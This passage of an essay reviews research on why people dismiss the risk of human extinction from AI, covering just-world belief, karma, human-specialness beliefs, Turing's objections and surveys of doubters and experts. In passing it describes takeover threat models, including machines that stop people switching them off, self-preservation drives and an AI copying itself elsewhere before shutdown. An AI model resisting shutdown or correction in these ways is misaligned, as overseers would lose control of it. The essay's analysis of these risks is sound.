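Feinberg and Willer later doubted whether their results were reliable. With two colleagues, they wrote that the original studies were underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect dependably, and that public opinion on climate change had since shifted. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 participants, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments. The abstract gives no results.

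Feinberg and Willer also worked with many other researchers on *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). In five replication studies with 3,216 participants, the team found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people. The abstract doesn't name the strategies, so it doesn't show whether the team retested the just-world result.

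The team then tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. A journal had accepted the design before the researchers knew the results, which makes it harder to report only the successes. Six messages changed several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly, contrary to theories that a message has to suit its audience's beliefs. Feinberg and Willer's explanation is one such theory, though it concerns belief in a just world rather than party. The small effects make it hard to believe that one short film could make one group 29% more sceptical than another.

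Gloomy messages may still backfire with some people. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages about disastrous consequences increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other approach, by 12% according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But they also lowered support for climate policy among sceptics and reduced the effort that participants in general put into a task that paid for planting trees.

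Feinberg and Willer would have predicted something like the sceptics' reaction, but other explanations are at least as plausible. A sceptic who already thinks that campaigners exaggerate will find a catastrophic message more exaggerated than a mild one. Supporters may react the opposite way. When Kaplan asked about the charity's films, Keith Gaby, its communications director for climate, said that strong messages help to activate people who already agree. The willingness to share gloomy messages seems to support his claim.

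Research on a related idea also gives little reason for confidence. People who strongly tend to see their country's social and economic system as fair are more likely to deny environmental problems. An influential study found that this link disappeared when researchers presented environmental action as patriotic. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a later attempt to replicate that finding, which gave it only limited and mixed support.

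### Belief in karma

Belief in karma can affect what people expect in everyday life. *Variability and Belief in Karma* suggests that if a kind man suddenly falls ill, his friends may think he is more likely to recover because he is kind.

Many people believe in karma without much contact with the religions that teach it, according to *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?*. Belief in karma differs from belief in a just world, and people who believe strongly in one are only moderately more likely to believe in the other. A believer in a just world may be thinking of courts, employers and neighbours, who punish or reward people quite soon. Karma can take effect long afterwards, or in another life, where no person could enforce it.

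This difference could make some believers in karma less likely to deny a danger, because those who expect rebirth can reconcile even extinction with justice. People who believe in everyday karma but not rebirth can't reconcile them this way, and may react more like believers in a just world.

Lerner studied how people judge somebody who is already suffering, but research on karma also covers predictions, and in that respect it is closer to the question of why people dismiss extinction from AI. *Variability and Belief in Karma* and *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?* partly concern what people expect to happen, such as whether a cheat will have bad luck later. These forecasts are about individuals, however. To predict the fate of humanity in the same way, a person would have to decide what humanity as a whole deserves. Someone impressed by the eradication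 of smallpox might expect survival, while someone appalled by war and factory farming might expect the worst. Belief in karma could therefore make people either more or less worried about AI.

### From climate change to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the just-world belief affects what people think about extinction from AI. The climate experiments are the nearest substitute, though in some ways extinction should threaten the belief even more than climate change. Climate change harms some people much more than others, so someone who wants to see it as just can look for what the worst-affected people did differently, such as building a house on a flood plain. Extinction would kill everyone, including people who had campaigned against dangerous AI.

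People would also find it hard to blame the victims of human extinction, because they would be among them. Rubin and Peplau describe an experiment in which people were less inclined to disparage an accident victim if they expected to be in a similar position. If nobody wants to say that humanity deserves to die, denying the risk is one of the few ways left to protect the belief in a just world.

But nobody has yet died in such a disaster, and the experiments on innocent victims suggest that the lack of visible victims makes a large difference. Lerner's students reacted strongly to a woman who seemed to be in pain in the next room, while people who only read about a victim reacted much less. Most people know the danger from AI as an argument about the future, not about any particular person. Such an argument may hardly threaten anyone's belief in a just world. If so, people who dismiss it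 probably have some other reason.

Lerner expected that people who have time to think about a remote case will mostly say what they consider reasonable and kind. This would keep them from insulting a victim, but it might not keep them from doubting a prediction of extinction, since it isn't unkind to think that everyone will live. The small effects in recent studies of victims are therefore weaker evidence against the idea that belief in a just world leads people to deny a danger than against the idea that it leads them to blame victims.

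Whether people see a remedy could matter just as much. In Lerner and Simmons's experiment, students who knew that the victim would receive money instead of shocks had less need to think badly of her, and in the first climate experiment the article about solutions made strong believers less sceptical. The basic remedy for climate change is well known, though expensive. The remedy for AI is less obvious, because researchers disagree about how to make very capable systems safe and a single person can do little to stop companies from building them. On Feinberg and Willer's account, a warning without a remedy should provoke more denial than one that ends with a proposal, such as an international agreement to slow development. However, a danger that governments can prevent is less likely to kill everyone, so readers who become calmer after hearing a proposal may simply have lowered their estimate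 of the risk.

People who believe in a just world may also direct their anger at whoever causes the harm. In another study that Rubin and Peplau describe, student nurses judged a young woman injured in a car accident. Strong believers in a just world thought worse of her than weak believers did when she had caused the accident by driving without her glasses, but better of her when another driver had caused it. Rubin and Peplau suggest that in the second case the strong believers were angry with the other driver instead. The danger from AI is also caused by identifiable people, at the companies that build the systems, so a strong believer might accept that the danger is real and want those companies punished, which is the opposite of what the worldview explanation predicts.

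An experiment on AI would need to separate what people deserve from what is likely to happen. Researchers could give everyone the same technical argument for extinction, along with a description of humanity as either cruel or kind in ways unrelated to AI. Strong believers in a just world should then judge extinction more likely if they read that humanity is cruel. Telling readers that people had ignored safety warnings would not work as well, because ignoring warnings makes a disaster more likely whether or not people deserve it.

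The sample would have to be large. The average effect in the experiments on victims was 0.15 standard deviations. Suppose the difference in responses to the two descriptions is larger for strong believers than for weak ones by the same amount. If half the participants were strong believers, the researchers would need about 5,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting this extra difference.

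## Studies of the belief that humans are special

Someone who thinks no machine could ever match people can dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI without any view about God or justice. But people mean several things by "humans are special," and only some of them conflict with the argument that AI could cause extinction. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people react when machines come close to human abilities, mostly to find out whether people would buy from robots, feel threatened by them or treat them well. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about why people resist the idea of extinction from AI.

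### Three beliefs about human specialness

Some people believe that humans have abilities no machine can match. This belief conflicts with the first step of the four-step argument, in which machines come to exceed human abilities, only if those abilities help give people control over their surroundings. A machine that can't write a moving elegy might still plan better than a government. If the missing ability is moral judgement, the belief is a reason to expect more danger, because a powerful machine that can't tell right from wrong is less likely to have goals that suit us.

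Others believe that only humans have a soul or an inner life. This belief doesn't refute the argument that AI could cause human extinction, since a machine that feels nothing could still stop people from switching it off if its training had produced that behaviour. The argument is just as strong when restated in terms of what the machine's behaviour brings about, which answers a believer who might object that nothing can have goals without an inner life. If the belief is true, extinction may be even worse, since machines that outlived humanity would have no experiences of their own.

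People who believe that humanity has a guaranteed destiny can accept every claim about machines in the argument that AI could cause human extinction and still reject its conclusion. The belief often comes from religious doctrine, but atheists can hold it too, for example if they are certain that people will one day settle other planets.

The table shows how each belief might change the estimate of someone who would otherwise give the four steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The numbers are only illustrative.

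| Belief | Change to the four probabilities | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | None | 18% |
| Machines will never match humans at planning and science | Step 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | About 2% |
| Machines will never have moral judgement | Step 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | About 29% |
| Machines will never have a soul or an inner life | None | 18% |
| Humanity has a guaranteed destiny | Step 4 falls from 0.9 to 0 | 0 |

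### Turing's two objections

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the game, an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing then replied to objections, two of which concern human specialness.

According to the "theological objection", thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Turing rejected this argument but answered it in theological terms. He thought it limited God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would not be usurping God's power any more than parents do, because in both cases they only provide a home for a soul that God creates.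 Turing added that theological arguments had a poor record, and recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against the idea that the earth moves.

Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, argues that Turing's reply fails and that the objection is much stronger than most people assume. One weakness of the reply is that it shows at most what God could do, while the objection is about what God has done. A Christian can agree that God could give a soul to an elephant and still be confident that he hasn't. But even if the objection is sound and thinking requires a soul, that wouldn't make anyone safer, because a machine without a soul may still design a weapon that works.

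Turing summed up the "heads in the sand" objection as "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't think. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but it affects most of those who consider the question. In his view, people like to believe that they are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this superiority to be necessary, because then they couldn't lose their commanding position. He suspected that this feeling made the theological objection popular. He also expected it to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do. He didn't consider the objection worth refuting and suggested consoling its supporters instead, perhaps with the transmigration of souls.

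This is an early version of the worldview explanation, almost sixty years older than Yudkowsky's essay. Turing's only evidence for it was his own impression. He was more charitable in explaining why people say that a machine will never be kind, have a sense of humour or do something really new. They have seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines must be like that. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

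Turing's two explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who doubts machines because the ones he knows are poor should change his mind when he uses better ones. If he needs humans to be superior, he should respond to better machines by finding another human ability to be proud of.

### The "AI effect"

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, became interested in people's reactions to AI when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. People who discussed its victories seemed defensive to them and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. With each new advance, Monin said, someone would object that it was "just mimicry and pattern matching", although humans learn by imitation too.

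The two psychologists listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, communicating and forecasting the future, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

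About 800 other people then read an article, half of them about an artificial intelligence revolution and half about the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". They found it repeatedly in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. In one experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

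The effect may be small, because with about 400 people in each group, a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant. Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would start to consider logic and language less essential to being human, but this did not happen. People who want to protect their sense of superiority might be expected to play down whatever machines do well, so the results only partly support Turing's suspicion.

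It also provides little evidence about the danger from AI, because the participants rated what matters in a human being, not what machines can do. The abilities a machine would need to take control, such as forecasting and communicating, are mostly on the shared list. A reader who decides that love is the most important part of being human can still believe that a machine without love might kill her.

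Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, and they wonder whether people who use them every day still feel threatened. Other experiments suggest that the reaction depends on what the machines are good at. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who see social and emotional abilities in a machine attribute a humanlike mind to it and then see actual people as somewhat less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that participants who had seen robots dance, for example, were more willing to accept workplaces that replaced employees' meals with shakes. But when the robots had extreme abilities unlike any human's, participants saw people as more human than before. The belief that humans are special might therefore weaken as people use friendly chatbots, but strengthen if they encounter a strange and very powerful machine.

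### Robots without souls

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the belief in an immaterial mind or soul the "common sense" view, because it is part of everyday thinking and language. Philosophers call it substance dualism. One well-known difficulty, which Elisabeth of Bohemia and René Descartes discussed in letters as early as 1643, is explaining how an immaterial mind could move a material body. People can feel sure that a robot has no soul without resolving this difficulty.

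De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) found in six experiments, reported in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, that people tend to deny robots an inner life even when told that the robots can do everything a person can. In one experiment, 201 people saw a picture of a woman who worked in a health store. Half of them read that she was a robot of the near future, that nobody could tell such robots from humans, and that they could do everything human employees do at work. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave the human an average of 7.01 for having consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, and gave the robot 1.72. They may have accepted the robot's abilities only for the sake of the story.

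De Freitas and colleagues think people deny robots these qualities partly because it suits them. In their last experiment, participants who had read that robots worked in dangerous conditions were less willing to grant that the robots could understand harm. This is good evidence that self-interest can influence what people believe about machines. However, the motive in that experiment was to use robots without feeling guilty, whereas Turing had in mind people who want to feel safe from machines. Such people might deny different abilities for different reasons.

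*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) offers an explanation that requires no such motive. People may have the intuition, rightly or wrongly, that consciousness involves more than processing information. It also notes that people in Japan are more inclined to attribute feelings or even souls to inanimate objects, and that attitudes elsewhere could change quickly once people spend time with more humanlike machines.

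Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes closest to testing whether dualism makes people feel safer. They randomly assigned 200 people to watch a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they couldn't. The first video drew on physicalism, which explains the mind entirely by physical processes in the brain, and the second on dualism. Participants then wrote why the professor was probably right, a technique that makes people more likely to adopt a view. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second.

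Despite this large difference, the two groups rated the threat to human safety about the same, averaging 4.21 and 4.33. The experimenters also offered to donate a dollar on each participant's behalf, either to a group that promotes humanlike robots or to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which they described as working to prevent the development of such robots. The centre was chosen by 60% of the group that had heard that robots can't have minds and 50% of the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

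If a belief in souls reassured people about machines, the second group should have felt safer. But with only 200 participants, the study could have missed a true difference of more than half a point in how much threat people saw. The participants had also just seen a picture of a humanoid shop assistant, so they were probably not thinking about human extinction. And a belief picked up from a short video may not affect people the same way as one held since childhood.

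### Machines that act and machines that feel

People seem to fear autonomous machines more reliably than sentient ones. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary digital assistant. In some versions, Corion was autonomous and could turn itself on and change its own goals. In others, it was sentient and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be to people, including future generations.

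Reading about an autonomous Corion raised these ratings in all three experiments that varied its autonomy, by about 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations. The smallest effect came from the largest experiment, which had 1,451 participants. Reading about a sentient Corion raised the ratings by 0.32 standard deviations in one experiment but made no reliable difference in the two larger ones. This pattern fits the argument that AI could cause human extinction, which depends on what machines do rather than what they feel.

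In practice, though, people don't keep sentience and autonomy apart. In the experiment that described only Corion's feelings, participants who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it felt nothing. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this is why sentience seemed threatening in that experiment. In the larger experiments, participants read separately whether Corion could act on its own, so they had less need to guess. The same inference could also reassure people. Someone who is sure that machines have no inner life may assume that they can't pursue goals either, and so dismiss the danger. That would misunderstand the argument, but a belief in souls could plausibly reduce worry in this way.

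In none of these experiments did researchers ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and researchers who do ask about extinction tend to measure other traits. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a survey of Americans' views on "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The researchers also measured personality, self-esteem, loneliness and interest in technology. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's views of AI depend on how close they are to the technology, how much they know about it and how the media present it. The idea that a belief in human uniqueness lowers people's estimates of extinction risk is therefore a conjecture.

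### Test scores and understanding

People who believe that humans have abilities machines can't match have had to give up some of their examples. In 1950, Turing mentioned claims that a machine would never learn from experience or use words properly. In July 2023, Simmons wrote that algorithms were designing drugs, negotiating deals and composing music. De Freitas and colleagues report that some robots and digital copies of real people can already pass for human in favourable conditions. Anyone who wants to rely on a human ability for protection now needs a specific reason to think that machines won't acquire it, although these examples don't show that machines will surpass people at everything.

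Defenders of human uniqueness reply that a machine can perform well without understanding. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), AI manipulates symbols or mathematical models without any intention or experience. On this view, a high test score is evidence of understanding in a person, because of how people learn, but not in a machine that reaches the answer some other way. Even among people, a student who has memorised old exam papers may get top marks and then not know what to do on her first day at work. Tests also consist of questions somebody has already written, while much of good judgement is noticing which question to ask.

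The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made a similar case in 1949. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination. The examiner asks the machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and it replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that Jefferson would no longer dismiss the machine's answers as an easy trick if it could keep answering this well.

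Jefferson and Turing may have meant different things by "understanding". If it means the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, a machine that lacks it is less dangerous, but people can test for it with new problems and longer tasks, and a machine that lacks it now may gain it later. If it means conscious experience of what one knows, perhaps no test could settle whether a machine has it, but a machine could be just as dangerous without it. The defenders' reply therefore counts against the first step of the argument only if it is about what machines will be able to do.

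### Why the belief can increase worry

People can fear AI because they value human uniqueness. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, such as the loss of jobs or lives, from symbolic threats to a group's values or identity. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who read about an autonomous robot saw a greater realistic threat, to safety and resources, and a greater symbolic threat, to human uniqueness. They were also more willing to support halting robotics research. In other research that De Freitas and colleagues summarise, people who believed more firmly in the uniqueness of human nature reacted more negatively to humanlike robots.

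Religious versions of the belief may work the same way. *God or the Machine?* gave the belief that God created humans in his image as a possible reason why more devout Americans see AI as more of a threat. Pope Leo XIV insists on human dignity while calling for slower AI development. A woman who believes that only a person can comfort the dying might campaign against robot nurses. That wouldn't mean she thinks robots could kill everyone, but she might well support the same restrictions as people who do.

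But a threat to human uniqueness doesn't always put people off. In the experiment with the two videos, participants who had heard that robots could have minds thought robots blurred the line between humans and machines more than the other group did (an average of 5.06 compared with 4.08). Yet they were also more comfortable with the idea of shopping in a store where a robot worked, and more interested in having a robot companion.

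## The reasons doubters give, and whether hidden motives matter

Researchers have also asked doubters why they doubt. Most of the published answers are about AI itself or problems that seem more urgent, not God, justice or the human place in the world. If the worldview explanation is right about these people, they have left out part of the reason, perhaps because they are unaware of it.

### What Americans said in 2023

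The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, released the 2023 statement that Chalmers and many others signed. It placed extinction from AI alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 US adults on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, whether they agreed with the statement and why.

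Of these, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their answers into themes and a second checked the sorting. An answer could fall under several themes, and the researchers counted only what respondents explicitly said.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | What people meant |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe out humanity, though it may do other harm |
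| Not yet | 21.6% | AI isn't advanced enough to be a danger now |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can regulate it or switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do harm |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The most common reason doubters gave was that other problems mattered more, which people can believe without denying that AI could kill everyone. The statement compared AI with nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone could think this and still want governments to act on AI. Younger respondents were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and many of them probably had climate change in mind.

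Rethink Priorities lists no theme for religion, justice or human uniqueness. A few people may still have mentioned God in answers that went under another heading. But the list includes a theme that only two people raised, so the researchers would probably have reported a religious one if it had come up often. The nearest theme is "not capable", which covers about 17 people. Some of them said that AI can't be conscious, and one thought it had no reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotion. A belief in human specialness could encourage this inference from "no inner life" to "no goals".

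An unstated belief could most easily lie behind the "not extinction" answers. About 80 people gave an answer of this kind, and few of them also said that AI was not yet dangerous or not capable of harm. Someone certain that God would never allow extinction might write "AI won't wipe us out", and so might an engineer who has studied the question for years.

These answers date from 2023, and people may have since dropped the reasons that depended on what the technology could do then. One respondent, for example, pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. No newer survey seems to have asked the public to explain their doubts in their own words. Rethink Priorities asked an open question in 2024, but it was about likely causes of extinction. The 2023 sample was also young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and the researchers did not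 weight it to match the US population.

### What AI experts said

Experts are likely to give more technical reasons. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of those invited. Two thirds were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The respondents rated nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

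The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

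Some people who believed the danger is exaggerated still thought it warranted concern. While 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Many of the experts hardly knew the arguments for the risk. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is the main support for the third step of the four-step argument, in which humans lose the power to correct the machines. Only 23% were familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that people can always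 turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger more because they haven't read about it than because they disagree with what they have read. This would be a simpler explanation than the one based on worldview. But their doubt could also be the reason they haven't read about it. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense seldom learns its terms, and her ignorance isn't evidence that she is wrong. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that the risks are overstated was also modest, at −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. The handful of safety researchers, who were both well read and worried, may account for much of the correlation.

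None of the nine statements mentioned God or justice, so the survey could not have found a religious motive. An open question at least lets people mention one. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a much larger survey run in June and July 2024. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had written papers on AI and analysed replies from 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

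Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Another 4% worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and many people think a failure to do so is what could lead to extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' concerns were far more immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests.

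However, people who name another worry may still think extinction is possible. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who says 5% could still name misinformation as the bigger concern because it is already happening.

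O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys like Grace's because they think asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and hides their uncertainty. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. These are fair criticisms of the 5% figure, but the 3.4% still doesn't measure disbelief.

Their own results suggest that forecasts about the technology matter a great deal. About 5% of the researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) is inevitable worried most about existential risk or control, compared with 1% of those who thought it isn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. As in the public polls, the doubts about general intelligence could come from either a belief in human specialness or a low opinion of current software.

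Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to extract arguments about AI's dangers from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of hours-long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists, released between 2018 and 2026. They then paired optimists with pessimists and identified the points where each pair's arguments first conflicted. On existential risk, about two thirds of these points concerned cause and effect or the future, 19% concerned present facts, and 11% concerned values.

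This makes the dispute look like an ordinary disagreement about technology, but Koçak and colleagues analysed only what speakers said, which they caution may not match their private reasons. A guest who trusts in God might also give only engineering reasons on a podcast about engineering.

### Grounds for doubt that need no religion

The best arguments for doubt are equally strong whether or not the people making them are religious. They support a lower estimate of q, the chance of extinction if nothing outside humanity intervenes, and don't depend on whether anything would intervene.

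Some doubters argue that machines will not gain a decisive advantage over people soon or suddenly. In the podcast interviews, ten speakers argued that AI was still narrow and that human-level intelligence might need major new discoveries. Some of those interviews are years old, and systems have since become much more general. A stronger argument is that intelligence can't improve itself without limit. Removing one obstacle in a complicated system exposes the next. Science also improves its own tools, yet it uses exponentially more resources to keep progressing at a steady rate. A self-improving AI might face the same difficulty, and it would need data centres that take years to build. If so, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. This argument is a reason to think a sudden takeover is less likely, although a gradual one could still happen.

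Doubters also argue that nobody has shown how very capable machines could kill every human. A war or pandemic could kill billions of people and still leave survivors on remote islands, in submarines or in mountain villages. Extinction requires something that reaches all of them or makes the whole planet uninhabitable. People who fear AI often reply that a chess beginner can be sure he will lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. The doubter can answer that the beginner knows the rules and knows that grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, while machines have no comparable record against humanity. The lack of a demonstrated route is therefore a reason to lower the probability of extinction, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero, because a more capable opponent may find a route that people haven't thought of.

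Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that defences will keep pace with dangers. He expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, replies that defences normally improve after something has gone wrong, and that humanity would have no second attempt after extinction. Koçak and colleagues compare the two men's views and find that both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how gradually capable systems will arrive and whether their failures will be recoverable. Evidence could in principle settle both points.

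Doubters also point out that earlier predictions of apocalypse failed. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for an apocalyptic event. The list is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so people can only ever see the failures. Most of the predictions also came from religion. Their failure shows that counting years in scripture is a poor way to forecast, but it has little bearing on arguments from computer science.

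The record of AI forecasters is more relevant. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised far more than they delivered, and a government-funded British review in 1973 described widespread disappointment. Japan's ambitious Fifth Generation computer project ended quietly in 1992. More recently, forecasters have also been too cautious, for instance by expecting a program to take longer than it did to beat the best Go players. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about dates, including forecasts that nothing will have happened by a given date.

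Finally, some critics think talk of extinction does harm whether or not the risk is real. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they argue it distracts society from dangers AI already poses to privacy, workers' rights and people who face discrimination. Someone could accept this argument about where attention should go and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

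### Motives that people may not know they have

Supporters of the worldview explanation can accept all of this and reply that people often don't know why they believe things. A man who is afraid of flying may sincerely say that he takes the train for the scenery. Similarly, someone who has always felt that humanity is safe may hear about AI, look for an objection, decide that people could switch it off, and later remember that objection as the source of his confidence. Rethink Priorities concedes that its respondents' reasons may be rationalisations of this sort.

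The reply shows that the surveys can't refute the worldview explanation, but it isn't evidence for that explanation. If a person with a hidden trust in God or justice would say and do exactly what an honest doubter would, supposing that this trust exists explains nothing about either of them. One could use the same reasoning to attribute any other motive to a doubter, such as a secret love of machines. The forum writer had this problem when he counted his friends' silence, jokes and objections all as signs that they couldn't cope.

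However, even a motive that is hard to detect may show in how a person responds to a counterargument. Suppose a woman says she isn't worried because people can always switch off a computer. She puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and says she would put it at 10% without the off switch. A friend then persuades her that an AI could copy itself to other machines before anyone reached the switch. If she still says 1% and offers a new reason, the off switch probably wasn't what made her feel safe.

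It matters that she gave her figures in advance. Rethink Priorities notes that people may have several reasons to disagree, each sufficient on its own. Someone with five good reasons is right to keep their view after losing one, but an impatient opponent could mistake this for evasion.

Another trace would be a double standard. A man might accept experts' warnings about a pandemic on little evidence but demand a laboratory demonstration before taking a warning about AI seriously. If he also demanded a demonstration for other threats that could kill everyone, but not for threats that would leave survivors, that would fit a belief that extinction is not allowed. None of the surveys of doubters tested for either trace. Either would suggest a hidden influence, but not necessarily a religious one, since pride, habit or party loyalty can leave the same traces.

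### When the origin of a belief matters

Even if researchers found that a doubter's confidence came from a childhood faith, that would not show she is wrong about AI. Judging a belief false because of how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. A man may go back to check the stove only because he is anxious, but his anxiety doesn't affect whether the stove is on.

The origin of a belief does matter when one person relies on another's judgement. Imagine that someone thinks it equally likely that a new AI system is safe or dangerous, and then hears an engineer call it safe. How much this should reassure him depends on how likely she would be to say so in each case:

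odds of safe to dangerous afterwards = odds before × (chance she says "safe" if it is safe ÷ chance she says "safe" if it is dangerous).

If she would call a safe system safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 30% of the time, the ratio is 3. The odds of safety go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the chance of danger falls from 50% to 25%. If she would call the system safe whatever she found, the ratio is 1 and the chance of danger stays at 50%. Her opinion is then not evidence that the system is safe or that it is dangerous. If she publishes her test results, he can check them whatever her motives are.

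By this standard, other people can learn nothing about AI from the confidence of a Christian like Tim Groves, who is certain from prophecy that AI won't destroy humanity. He would be just as certain if AI were much more dangerous. That doesn't make him unreasonable. He could say that other evidence, such as the history of Israel or his own experience of prayer, supports his trust in scripture. Anyone who wants to change his mind would have to discuss that evidence. His belief would be closed to evidence only if nothing about scripture or history could change it either.

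Some people told Rethink Priorities that AI was "not yet" a threat. If they meant what they wrote, their doubt should weaken as the technology improves. Sincerity is harder to test in those who said only that AI won't cause extinction, because they didn't say what their view depends on.

### The same test for those who expect doom

People who expect AI to kill everyone can have hidden motives too, and some of them have looked for their own. One person trained in mathematics and computer science, who had once planned to work on AI safety, described such a motive in a forum post. The writer's skills already offered good pay, enjoyable work and public respect, but not cosmic significance, which the cause of saving humanity supplied. The writer had also come to distrust words such as "self-driving", which suggests that a car has intentions, and preferred "pre-driven", since such cars only follow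 what engineers set up in advance. After rewording the arguments for the danger in this way, the writer no longer found any of them convincing.

This account is the reverse of Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's, and like theirs it can't show how common the bias is. The writer also suggested that the probability that AI safety work is effective could be below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is roughly the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the whole Earth. A list of one's own past biases couldn't justify such an extreme number.

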